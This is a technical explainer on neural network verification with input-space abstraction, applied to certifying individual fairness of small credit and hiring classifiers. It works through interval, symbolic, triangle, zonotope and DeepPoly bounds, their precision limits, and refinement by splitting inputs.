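# Input-space abstraction in neural network verification and its use in checking fairness

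## What it means to verify that a neural network is fair

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. In fairness verification, the property is that a person's sex, race or age does not affect the network's decision. There are usually too many possible inputs to list, so verifiers work on whole regions at once. They replace each region with a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for every attribute, and compute bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs inside it. This is usually called input-space abstraction, though the term is somewhat loose.

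The classifiers under study take one table row describing a person and return one of two classes. The same few datasets recur across studies. German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes and is used to predict credit risk. Adult Census describes 32,561 people by 13 attributes and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Compas covers 6,172 people and is used to predict the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks, most of them from the data-science site Kaggle, trained on German Credit, Adult Census and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. These networks are tiny by current standards, with 9 to 300 hidden neurons.

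*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that a coding mistake leads users of the German Credit dataset to think they can read a customer's sex from a combined column for marital status and sex, when they cannot. Biswas and Rajan nevertheless give their German Credit results with sex as the protected attribute, the input feature that should not affect the decision. Their verdicts may be correct about how the networks treat that column, but the column does not reliably record anyone's sex.

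All these networks are feed-forward, meaning that values pass in one direction through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming values by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For any given input, a ReLU neuron is either on, and outputs its positive total unchanged, or off, and outputs zero in place of a negative total.

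Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give an example small enough to work by hand, a network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, gender x₂ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The applicant passes if the output o is above zero and fails otherwise. A woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.12 and passes, while a man with the same record gets −0.48 and fails. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, so there are 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same record. Running all of them through the formulas shows that the woman passes and the man fails in six pairs. In one of the six, the man's output is exactly zero.

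Checking all 30 pairs amounts to a proof. Testing tries only some inputs, and a tester who drew ten of these pairs at random would miss all six violations about one time in fifteen. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that testing can show that discrimination is present, but never that it is absent. A verifier is supposed to show that it is absent. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes this as executing a network on an infinite set of inputs and showing that the network behaves correctly on all of them.

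In general, the verifier receives a network F, a set of inputs X and a property P, and must determine whether P holds for every member of X. Many tools do this by searching for a violation. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard query as a search for an input that meets the stated conditions and whose output breaks the desired property. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT in the tools' output) and the property holds. Otherwise, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. However, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers for one widely used class of NP-hard problems have become between a thousand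 and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

### Individual fairness and its variants

Write an input as a pair (x, s), where s holds the protected attributes and x everything else. A network f is individually fair for one input (x, s) if f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every other value s′ that the protected attributes can take. It is individually fair for a whole domain if

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for all x and all s, s′.

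Checking fairness for one person is easy when the protected attribute has only a few values, because it takes just one run of the network per value. Checking it for a whole domain requires a verifier. The definition does not require good outcomes. The hiring network is fair for the woman and the man who have a score of 1 and five years of experience, because it rejects both.

Papers use different names for the property. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier Libra, calls it causal fairness, and later authors also call it dependency fairness. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a general verification toolbox, uses "counterfactual fairness" when only the protected attribute changes and "individual fairness" for a stricter condition in which the other attributes may also change. Anyone comparing results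 across papers has to check which of these two conditions each result refers to.

Biswas and Rajan call that stricter condition ε-fairness. Two people count as similar if each unprotected attribute i differs by at most a set amount εᵢ, say five years of age, and the network must give similar people the same class whenever their protected attributes differ. Biswas and Rajan call the query "relaxed" because the two people's unprotected attributes no longer have to match exactly. This makes the condition harder for the network to meet, so every ε-fair network is individually fair, but an individually fair network may not be ε-fair.

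Over a full domain, where every combination of values is allowed, a network can be ε-fair with an age tolerance of at least one year only if it ignores age altogether, which is a demanding requirement for a credit model. To see why, suppose that the decision for some woman flips between the ages of 40 and 41. A man of 40 who matches her in everything else must get a decision that differs from hers at one of those two ages. Both ages are within the tolerance, so the network violates ε-fairness.

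Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, face the same problem with continuous attributes, where there are always inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. They require two classifications to agree only when the network's confidence in one of them exceeds a threshold, so low-confidence disagreements near the boundary don't count as violations. Akash and colleagues instead compare inputs whose unprotected attributes match exactly, and use ε to limit how far apart the two outputs may be.

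Targeted fairness instead means checking whether the network is individually fair to everyone whose attributes fall within lower and upper bounds set by a developer. The result doesn't cover people outside those bounds. Biswas and Rajan give the example of lending to people who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales. Urban and colleagues ask whether a network discriminates by gender against Hispanic people over 45.

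Group fairness, unlike individual fairness, compares averages, such as the share of men and the share of women who get a loan. Certifying it means adding up probabilities over regions of inputs. If unfair decisions affect as many men as women, the two shares may still be equal. Individual fairness is a worst-case condition, so a single pair of similar people who are treated differently violates it.

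### Two runs over the whole domain

Most work on neural network verification concerns local robustness. Given a single input x, such as a photograph, the verifier must show that the network assigns the same class to every x′ within a small distance δ of x. Individual fairness over a domain differs from local robustness in two ways.

This definition of fairness is relational: it compares two runs of the network. No single decision is unfair by this definition, so the woman's 0.12 is evidence of unfairness only when compared with the man's −0.48. Athavale and colleagues place fairness among the 2-safety properties, which relate two executions of the same program. They use a standard technique for such properties called self-composition, which feeds x and x′ to two copies of the network and treats the pair as one larger network. This doubles the number of input variables. It also squares the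 maximum number of activation patterns, because n ReLU neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and two copies allow up to 2ⁿ times 2ⁿ.

Individual fairness is also a global property. Local robustness fixes one input and varies only its neighbour, whereas in a global property both inputs are variables, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. A proof of individual fairness must therefore cover every person the input format can describe.

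Kim and colleagues explain that a robustness verifier can't check fairness simply by making δ large enough to cover the whole domain. It would then try to prove that *all* inputs receive the same class, which is false of any useful classifier. They also tried the more sensible approach of joining two copies of a network and passing the result to α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. It found counterexamples within seconds, reported that the network was unfair, and stopped without indicating whether the problem affected a handful of people or half the domain.

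Testing every input works for the hiring network but soon becomes impractical as the input domain grows. One of the German Credit networks in Biswas and Rajan's collection has only nine hidden neurons, but Kim and colleagues count over 435 trillion individuals in its input domain. Running the network once on each of them would take almost 14 years at a million per second. Faster hardware could make this case feasible because the network is so small. However, each additional attribute multiplies the count by the number of values it can take, and one real-valued attribute makes it infinite.

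### Sound, complete and precise

Urban (2024), in the lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, explains approximate proof with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, or €14.20 together. Rounding each price up to the next euro gives €16. A shopper with €15 can pay the bill, but the rounded total suggests otherwise, which is a false alarm. Rounding each price up to the next half euro instead gives exactly €15 and removes the false alarm.

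A verifier is sound if every network it declares fair is fair, just as rounding prices up never makes a bill look affordable when it is not. A verifier ensures soundness by over-approximation, computing a range that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Rounding up to whole euros is sound but incomplete, because a shopper with €15 may be able to afford a bill whose rounded total exceeds €15, and rounding cannot confirm this. Precision is how closely the computed bounds fit the real values, so rounding up to half euros is more precise than rounding up to whole euros.

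Albarghouthi's textbook divides verification methods into constraint-based and abstraction-based. Constraint-based methods, which the literature calls complete, translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods, called approximate, pass sets of values through the network. A complete method will eventually give an answer, but it may take a long time. When Biswas and Rajan gave an off-the-shelf constraint solver 30 hours on each of their 25 networks, it reached an answer for only one.

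A fairness verifier can thus return three verdicts:

- **Certified**: the tool has proved the network fair for the inputs in question.
- **Falsified**: it has proved a violation.
- **Undecided**: it has done neither, because time ran out or because the bounds were too loose.

Biswas and Rajan call a region "falsified" if it contains at least one counterexample. Kim and colleagues do so only if every person in the region would get a different decision if their protected attribute changed. Taken as a whole, the hiring network is falsified under the first definition, because six pairs violate fairness, but undecided under the second, because the other 24 pairs do not. Falsification rates from the two tools are therefore not comparable.

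*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) states formally that if a sound verifier certifies a network as fair, the network is fair, but the verifier may fail to certify a network that is fair. An undecided verdict is therefore not evidence of unfairness, and an apparent violation may not be either if it comes from bounds alone. When a tool produces a concrete pair of inputs, one can easily check the violation by running both through the real network and comparing the classes.

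Biswas and Rajan's results show how common undecided verdicts can be. With half an hour per network, their tool found fairness violations in 19 of the 25 networks, left six undecided and certified none. When they doubled the time and divided the domain into smaller regions, the tool found violations in three of the six, and the other three remained undecided.

### Three things called abstraction

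The word "abstraction" covers three different operations in this literature, and papers do not always separate them.

A verifier can describe a set of inputs by a shape. For example, the box "interview score from 1 to 5, experience from 0 to 5" represents all the applicants inside it, including those with two and a half years of experience if experience is real-valued.

Another is to bound the values inside the network when the input is such a shape. For women anywhere in that box, the weighted sum entering h₁ lies between 2 and 16, so this neuron is always on. Kim and colleagues' method then bounds the women's output between −0.2 and 2.64. The highest actual output for any of the 30 possible women is 2.52, so the bounds are a little loose, as over-approximations tend to be. For men, the bounds are −0.8 and 2.368. Both ranges contain zero, so neither group's decision is settled and the verdict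 for the box is undecided.

The remaining operation replaces the network with a simpler one. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under some limit for all inputs, so does the original's. A counterexample found on the smaller network may not be a counterexample for the original. If it isn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries the proof again.

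Zhang and Sun write that verification typically involves an "input space abstraction method". Their examples include Kim and colleagues, who bound values over boxes of inputs, and Elboher and colleagues, who shrink the network and leave the inputs unchanged. From here on, the term refers only to methods that describe inputs by shapes and bound what the network does with them.

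## Computing with sets of inputs: intervals, linear bounds and polyhedra

The method of passing whole regions through a network is based on abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied it to the robustness of neural networks in *AI2* (2018), which Urban credits as the first use of abstract interpretation to verify a network.

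In place of a region, the verifier stores an abstract element, a short description that stands for a set of concrete values. For example, the four numbers 0, 8, −1 and 1 can stand for every pair (x₁, x₂) with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Write γ(a) for the set that an element a stands for. An abstract domain is a family of such elements with a rule for each kind of layer. If a layer computes the function g, its rule g♯ turns one abstract element into another, and the rule is sound if

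g(v) ∈ γ(g♯(a)) for every element a and every v in γ(a).

In other words, the new element must over-approximate the layer's output. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) define soundness in essentially this way in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* and point out that sound rules compose. If the first layer's output lies in the set its rule returned, and the second layer's rule covers everything that layer can produce from that set, then the second layer's output is covered too, and so on through the last layer. Verifier designers therefore prove soundness once for each kind of layer, and it holds for every network built from those layers. If every value in the final set is above zero, everyone in the region gets the same class.

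### Boxes

The cheapest domain gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound and nothing else. Suppose a neuron has weights wᵢ and constant b, and its incoming values zᵢ lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Interval arithmetic bounds its weighted sum by

lower = b + Σ [max(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ]

upper = b + Σ [max(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ]

The upper bound uses the top of the range for each value with a positive weight and the bottom for each value with a negative weight. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. This analysis, usually called interval bound propagation (IBP), takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

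Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network with two inputs to show how loose these bounds can be:

z₁ = x₁ + 6x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 6x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

o = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

When x₁ is between 0 and 8 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts both z₁ and z₂ between −6 and 14, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14. The output o is then at least 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and at most 1.

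The true minimum of the output is −0.6. When both hidden neurons are on, the x₂ terms cancel and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 16. When only one is on, the sum is at most 8 + 6 = 14. So h₁ + h₂ is at most 16, and the output is at least 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

Every range in the interval calculation is exact for its own neuron. The first hidden neuron reaches 14 at the input (8, 1), and the second reaches 14 at (8, −1). But at (8, 1) the second neuron outputs only 2. Two separate ranges can't represent this relationship, so the box includes the impossible combination h₁ = h₂ = 14, which produces −1.8. The whole gap of 1.2 arises because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem, and it affects any calculation that treats related quantities as independent.

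### Symbolic intervals

One remedy is to bound each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs and convert them to numbers only when computing a range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that uses this method and ran 200 times faster on average than the solver-based verifiers of its time.

In an example from Urban's lectures, keeping the formulas gives exact ranges. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons, both always on, compute x₁ + x₂ + 4 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second from the first. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range 3 to 4 from 4 to 6 and gives 0 to 3. Subtracting the formulas instead gives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which lies between 1 and 2. One layer later, interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 for a neuron whose formula is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and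 whose true range is −1 to 1.

Formulas stay exact as long as every neuron is stable, meaning always on or always off within the region, because the network is then a linear function of its inputs. An unstable neuron is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, so its output is not linear. ReluVal replaces that output with plain numbers, which discards its dependence on the inputs. Both hidden neurons in Ma and colleagues' network are unstable, so symbolic intervals give −1.8 again.

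### The triangle relaxation

To keep the link through an unstable neuron, a verifier needs linear bounds on the ReLU itself. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. The graph of h = max(0, z) is then a line with one bend, and the smallest convex shape containing it is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

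h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Rüdiger Ehlers. The two lower edges follow the ReLU exactly, so the error comes from the upper edge, which touches the ReLU only at its ends. The error is largest at z = 0, where the edge is too high by −lu/(u − l). This maximum is small when the range of z barely crosses zero and large when the range extends far on both sides, as it tends to when one box covers a large part of a population. Dividing the region into smaller ones narrows these ranges.

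For Ma and colleagues' network, l is −6 and u is 14, so the upper edges are

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4. The right-hand side is at most 19.6, so the output is at least −0.96. Keeping the shared inputs in the formulas recovers 0.84 of the 1.2 lost with boxes. The remaining 0.36 comes from the error in the upper edges. At (8, 1), for instance, the edge for the second neuron allows 5.6 when the neuron outputs 2, and a tenth of that 3.6 excess reaches the output.

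### Zonotopes and DeepPoly

Keeping all three inequalities for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so faster domains use one lower line and one upper line. These domains all use the triangle's upper edge as the upper line but differ in their lower line.

A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of independent terms εᵢ, each ranging from −1 to 1. The inputs above become x₁ = 4 + 4ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Layers of weighted sums cause no error, because they only add and scale the terms. At an unstable ReLU, the usual rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines, here 0.7z and 0.7z + 4.2, and adds a fresh term for the position between them:

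h₁ = 4.9 + 2.8ε₁ + 4.2ε₂ + 2.1ε₃

h₂ = 4.9 + 2.8ε₁ − 4.2ε₂ + 2.1ε₄

The ε₂ terms represent the second input's effect on both neurons, and they cancel in the sum. Since h₁ + h₂ lies between 0 and 19.6, the output is again at least −0.96. One drawback is that the expression for h₁ alone ranges from −4.2 to 14, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a verifier built on zonotopes. Its rules also cover the smooth activation functions tanh and sigmoid, and remain sound despite floating-point rounding. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same pair of parallel lines in its verifier, Neurify, and reports that these lines remove 59.64% more overestimation error on average than symbolic intervals do.

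DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Its lower line is whichever of h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z leaves less area below the upper edge, so it is h ≥ z when u > −l and h ≥ 0 otherwise. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN, which another group published in 2018.

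The table compares the domains on the same network. The area is that of the shape each domain puts around one hidden neuron's ReLU.

| Domain | Bounds on h when z is between −6 and 14 | Area | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 to 14 | 280 | −1.8 to 1 |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 0 to 14 | 280 | −1.8 to 1 |
| Zonotopes, as in DeepZ | 0.7z to 0.7z + 4.2 | 84 | −0.96 to 1 |
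| DeepPoly | z to 0.7z + 4.2 | 60 | −0.96 to 1 |
| Triangle | max(0, z) to 0.7z + 4.2 | 42 | −0.96 to 1 |
| Exact | max(0, z) | 0 | −0.6 to 1 |

DeepPoly stores each neuron's bounds in terms of the previous layer. It computes numerical bounds by back-substitution, replacing every neuron in a bound with that neuron's own bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. In one of Urban's examples, an output has a true range of 2 to 3.5. Using the last hidden layer's numerical ranges gives 0 to 5. Going back one layer gives 2 to 5.5, going back two gives 1 to 5, and going back to the inputs gives 2 to 5. All four ranges are sound, so a verifier may stop early to save time or keep the best bound it has found.

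A variant that needs less computation immediately rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs and discards the intermediate formulas. On another of Urban's networks, it gives an output range of −1 to 6, while back-substitution gives 1 to 4. The output is the difference of two neurons that both contain the same unstable neuron's value. Back-substitution cancels that value exactly, but the variant has already replaced it with two separate bounds, so the dependency problem recurs one layer further into the network.

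### Choosing the slope

A smaller area does not always give a better bound. In the hiring network from the previous section, women have scores x₁ from 1 to 5 and experience x₃ from 0 to 5. Their output is 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ − h₂, where h₂ is an unstable neuron whose weighted sum z = −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃ lies between −1 and 1.8. An upper bound on the output needs a lower bound on h₂, and any line h₂ ≥ λz with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly would choose λ = 1, since 1.8 is larger than 1, and get an upper bound of 3.0, while λ = 0 gives 3.2. The parallel line, with a slope of about 0.643, gives 2.64, the figure that Kim and colleagues report. The best slope, 0.6, cancels x₃ and gives 2.6, the exact maximum when experience can take any value between 0 and 5.

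Current verifiers search for such slopes automatically. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the leading tools compute CROWN-style linear bounds in parallel on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound, which splits a problem wherever the bounds are too loose. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient methods, as in training a network. Its bounds are competitive with those from a linear-programming solver and take far less computation. It would not help with Ma and colleagues' network, because the lower bound on the output depends only on the upper edges, which have no slope to adjust.

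### Polyhedra and groups of neurons

A general polyhedron is a set described by any number of linear inequalities among any of the variables. DeepPoly restricts this to two inequalities and a numerical range per neuron. Keeping the full triangle for every unstable neuron is more precise, but Baader and colleagues point out that the number of linear bounds on a neuron can then grow exponentially with the network's depth. A verifier can instead pass the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, which finds the smallest value a linear expression can take while satisfying them. Computing tight bounds on the hidden neurons requires separate solver runs, and Salman and colleagues warn that practical networks may require millions of them.

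Even the solver would return −0.96 for Ma and colleagues' network, because each triangle describes one neuron in isolation. To do better, a verifier has to bound the two neurons together. For any given x₁, the sum h₁ + h₂ is at most 2x₁ or x₁ + 6, whichever is larger. Over the whole region this implies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 6,

which is 16 when x₁ is 8 and gives the exact minimum of −0.6. The inequality does not follow from the two triangles.

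Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, describes k-ReLU, a framework from a 2019 paper by Singh, Ganvir, Püschel and Vechev that computes constraints of this kind for k neurons at a time. Larger groups give more precise results but take more computation. The verifier that Singh et al. built on k-ReLU handled image classifiers of up to 100,000 neurons, hundreds of times the size of the largest network in Biswas and Rajan's collection.

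### Limits on precision

Mirman and colleagues show that training a network to be easy to analyse cannot always avoid loose bounds when the analysis uses boxes. Their example uses three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, and requires the network's output to be negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2, and positive at every point less than 1 away from 0. A network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but interval arithmetic cannot fully prove it for any ReLU network of any size.

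The reason is that the output must pass through zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two inputs, some box strictly between those inputs has interval bounds that include that output. Here, the bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 include zero, so they cannot prove that the output is positive there, even though it is.

This failure may occur only very close to the boundary between classes. An earlier theorem from the same group, which Baader and colleagues summarise, shows that any continuous function on a bounded region can be closely approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to exact. The two results are compatible because one concerns exact proofs and the other allows a small error. Neither helps much with verifying an existing network. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting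 an arbitrary network into a form suited to interval analysis is NP-hard.

Shallow networks have a stricter limit. Suppose points lie two units apart with alternating classes, and we want to use interval arithmetic to prove the class of everything within distance α of each point. Mirman and colleagues show that this is impossible for any network with one hidden layer if there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up). With α = 0.5, nine points are too many, even though the intervals around them are one unit apart.

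Triangles avoid some of these problems. Baader and colleagues show that for any convex function of one input made of straight pieces, there is a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. They also prove that this fails with two inputs, even for max(x, y), because no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. For example, the obvious network computes y + max(0, x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper edge is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. The exact maximum over a box is easy to find without triangles, since max(x, y) never decreases when an input increases and is therefore greatest at the corner where both inputs are largest.

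Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of verifiers, including those based on boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly, can never do better than the best convex relaxation of each activation function taken separately, which for ReLU is the triangle. To measure how much this limit matters in practice, they computed that optimum for image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. The smallest harmful change to an image's pixels that an attack could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change they could prove harmless with the relaxation. The optimum was also only slightly better than a much faster method from the same family. These ratios don't carry over directly to fairness, where the networks are smaller and the regions far wider, but there too, better bounds on individual ReLUs eventually stop helping.

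*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. It also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying the network exactly.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and it is also NP-complete because a proposed violation is quick to check. The difficulty comes from the unstable neurons. Once each of them is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy for a solver to handle, but 50 unstable neurons can allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons.

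*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that relaxing a whole layer at once is incomplete, even when each layer's relaxation is the best possible convex one. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set containing both reachable points also contains (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The next layers compute |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|, which is zero at (1, 1) but at least 1 everywhere the network can reach, so the relaxation's lower bound is too low by at least 1. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem.

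Mao and colleagues also prove that rewriting the network with extra neurons that leave its output unchanged restores exact bounds, as does dividing the input region into convex pieces and bounding the network on each piece.

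## Refining bounds that are too loose

When loose bounds leave a region undecided, the verifier can make its abstraction more precise, usually by dividing the region, and recompute the bounds.

### The refinement loop

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general loop, which researchers first developed for model checking, the automated verification of hardware and software:

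1. Analyse an over-approximation of the problem. If it contains no violation, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, take an input that appears to violate the property and run it through the real network. If the violation is real, the property is false.
3. If the real network behaves correctly on that input, the counterexample is spurious, which makes it a false alarm. Refine the abstraction and go back to step 1.

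The refinement loop is usually called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) because a spurious counterexample guides the choice of what to refine. The loop is sound because every round uses an over-approximation. Whether it terminates depends on the refinement step.

When a verifier that only computes bounds finds a range that includes forbidden values, it has no counterexample and has to pick an input to test. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, suggest the midpoint of the input region. If the network's output there is allowed, a violation may still exist elsewhere in the region, so the verifier refines the bounds without knowing whether they raised a false alarm.

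### Refining the network

The early versions of this loop refined the description of the network rather than dividing the inputs. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied networks with one hidden layer and the logistic activation function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Exact reasoning about this curve is impractical, so their tool, NeVer, covers it with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so boxes of height p/4 are enough. After each spurious counterexample, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again. This shrinks every box, wherever the counterexample was, so Pulina and Tacchella call their loop counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided.

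One test of NeVer used a network with three hidden neurons that predicts a robot arm's position along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All the positions in the training data were within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer proved in about six seconds that the prediction is always within 0.575 metres, and it found an input that takes the prediction beyond 0.55 metres. The proof took 11 rounds, during which p fell from 0.5 to about 0.19.

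Starting with a finer abstraction would have wasted time. The solver proved a limit of 0.65 metres in 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The basic reason to use refinement is that a coarse abstraction is often enough, and extra precision slows the solver even where it is not needed. The spurious counterexamples were also useful as training data. When NeVer added each one to the training set and retrained the network, it could prove a limit of 0.45 metres.

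It is less clear that using the counterexample to guide refinement helps. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, added this guidance to NeVer's successor, which handles ReLU networks with the triangle relaxation. Their method ranks each neuron by the area of its triangle and its relevance to the spurious counterexample, then treats the highest-ranked neurons exactly. It performed no better than the tool's existing method.

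Elboher and colleagues refine a smaller network that they build by merging neurons. Before merging, their method replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value either always pushes the network's output up or always pushes it down. Copies of the same type in the same layer can then merge. If they push the output up, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. One merge in their example turns

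8·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 4·max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) into 12·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂),

which is never smaller as long as x₁ and x₂ are not negative. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the value rises from 40 to 48. If the property is that the output never exceeds 45, this input is a spurious counterexample, and the method splits a merged neuron. All merging happens at the start, so repeated splitting eventually restores a network equivalent to the original. The loop therefore ends as long as the underlying solver does.

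Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a common verification benchmark of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, the solver Marabou finished 35 of 90 queries about the networks' safety properties without merging and 58 with it. On 900 robustness queries, merging reduced the number finished from 893 to 805, but it cut the median time for queries that both versions finished from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

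Like the merging method, NeVer abstracts the network rather than its inputs. Elboher and colleagues suggest combining their method with input-focused abstraction such as AI2's.

### Dividing the inputs

A verifier can split a region into pieces that together cover it. The property holds for the region if it holds for every piece, and a violation in one piece is a violation in the region. The lower bound for the whole region is the lowest of the pieces' lower bounds.

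The simplest approach is to fix a grid in advance, as Biswas and Rajan do by setting a maximum range for each attribute. The number of boxes grows quickly. Halving each of the 13 attributes in Adult Census gives 2¹³ = 8,192 boxes, and cutting each into four gives about 67 million. A grid also divides the parts of the population where the network's decision is obvious as finely as the parts where it is not. Biswas and Rajan found that dividing the inputs alone did not help their off-the-shelf solver, because it still had to analyze the whole network for each piece. Smaller regions help when the verifier uses them to tighten bounds or remove neurons.

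Bisection starts by computing bounds for the whole region. If they are inconclusive, it halves the range of one attribute and repeats the process on each half. The division therefore adapts to the network, with small boxes used only where the bounds on larger ones were inconclusive.

The choice of attribute matters. In Ma and colleagues' two-input network from the previous section, x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.96, and the true minimum is −0.6. Suppose the verifier halves x₁. In the upper half, where x₁ is between 4 and 8, each hidden neuron's weighted sum lies between −2 and 14, so the upper edges of the triangles are

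h₁ ≤ 0.875(x₁ + 6x₂) + 1.75

h₂ ≤ 0.875(x₁ − 6x₂) + 1.75.

Their sum is at most 1.75x₁ + 3.5, which is at most 17.5, so the output is at least −0.75. The lower half has a bound of −0.25, so the bound for the whole region rises from −0.96 to −0.75.

Halving x₂ instead raises the lower bound only to about −0.86. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always on, but the second neuron's weighted sum still ranges from −6 to 8. The other half is a mirror image. Halving x₂ does worse than halving x₁ even though it makes one neuron stable in each half, while halving x₁ leaves both neurons unstable in both halves.

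One more cut, at x₁ = 6, is enough. Both neurons are always on when x₁ is between 6 and 8, so the bound there is exactly −0.6, and the other two pieces have higher bounds.

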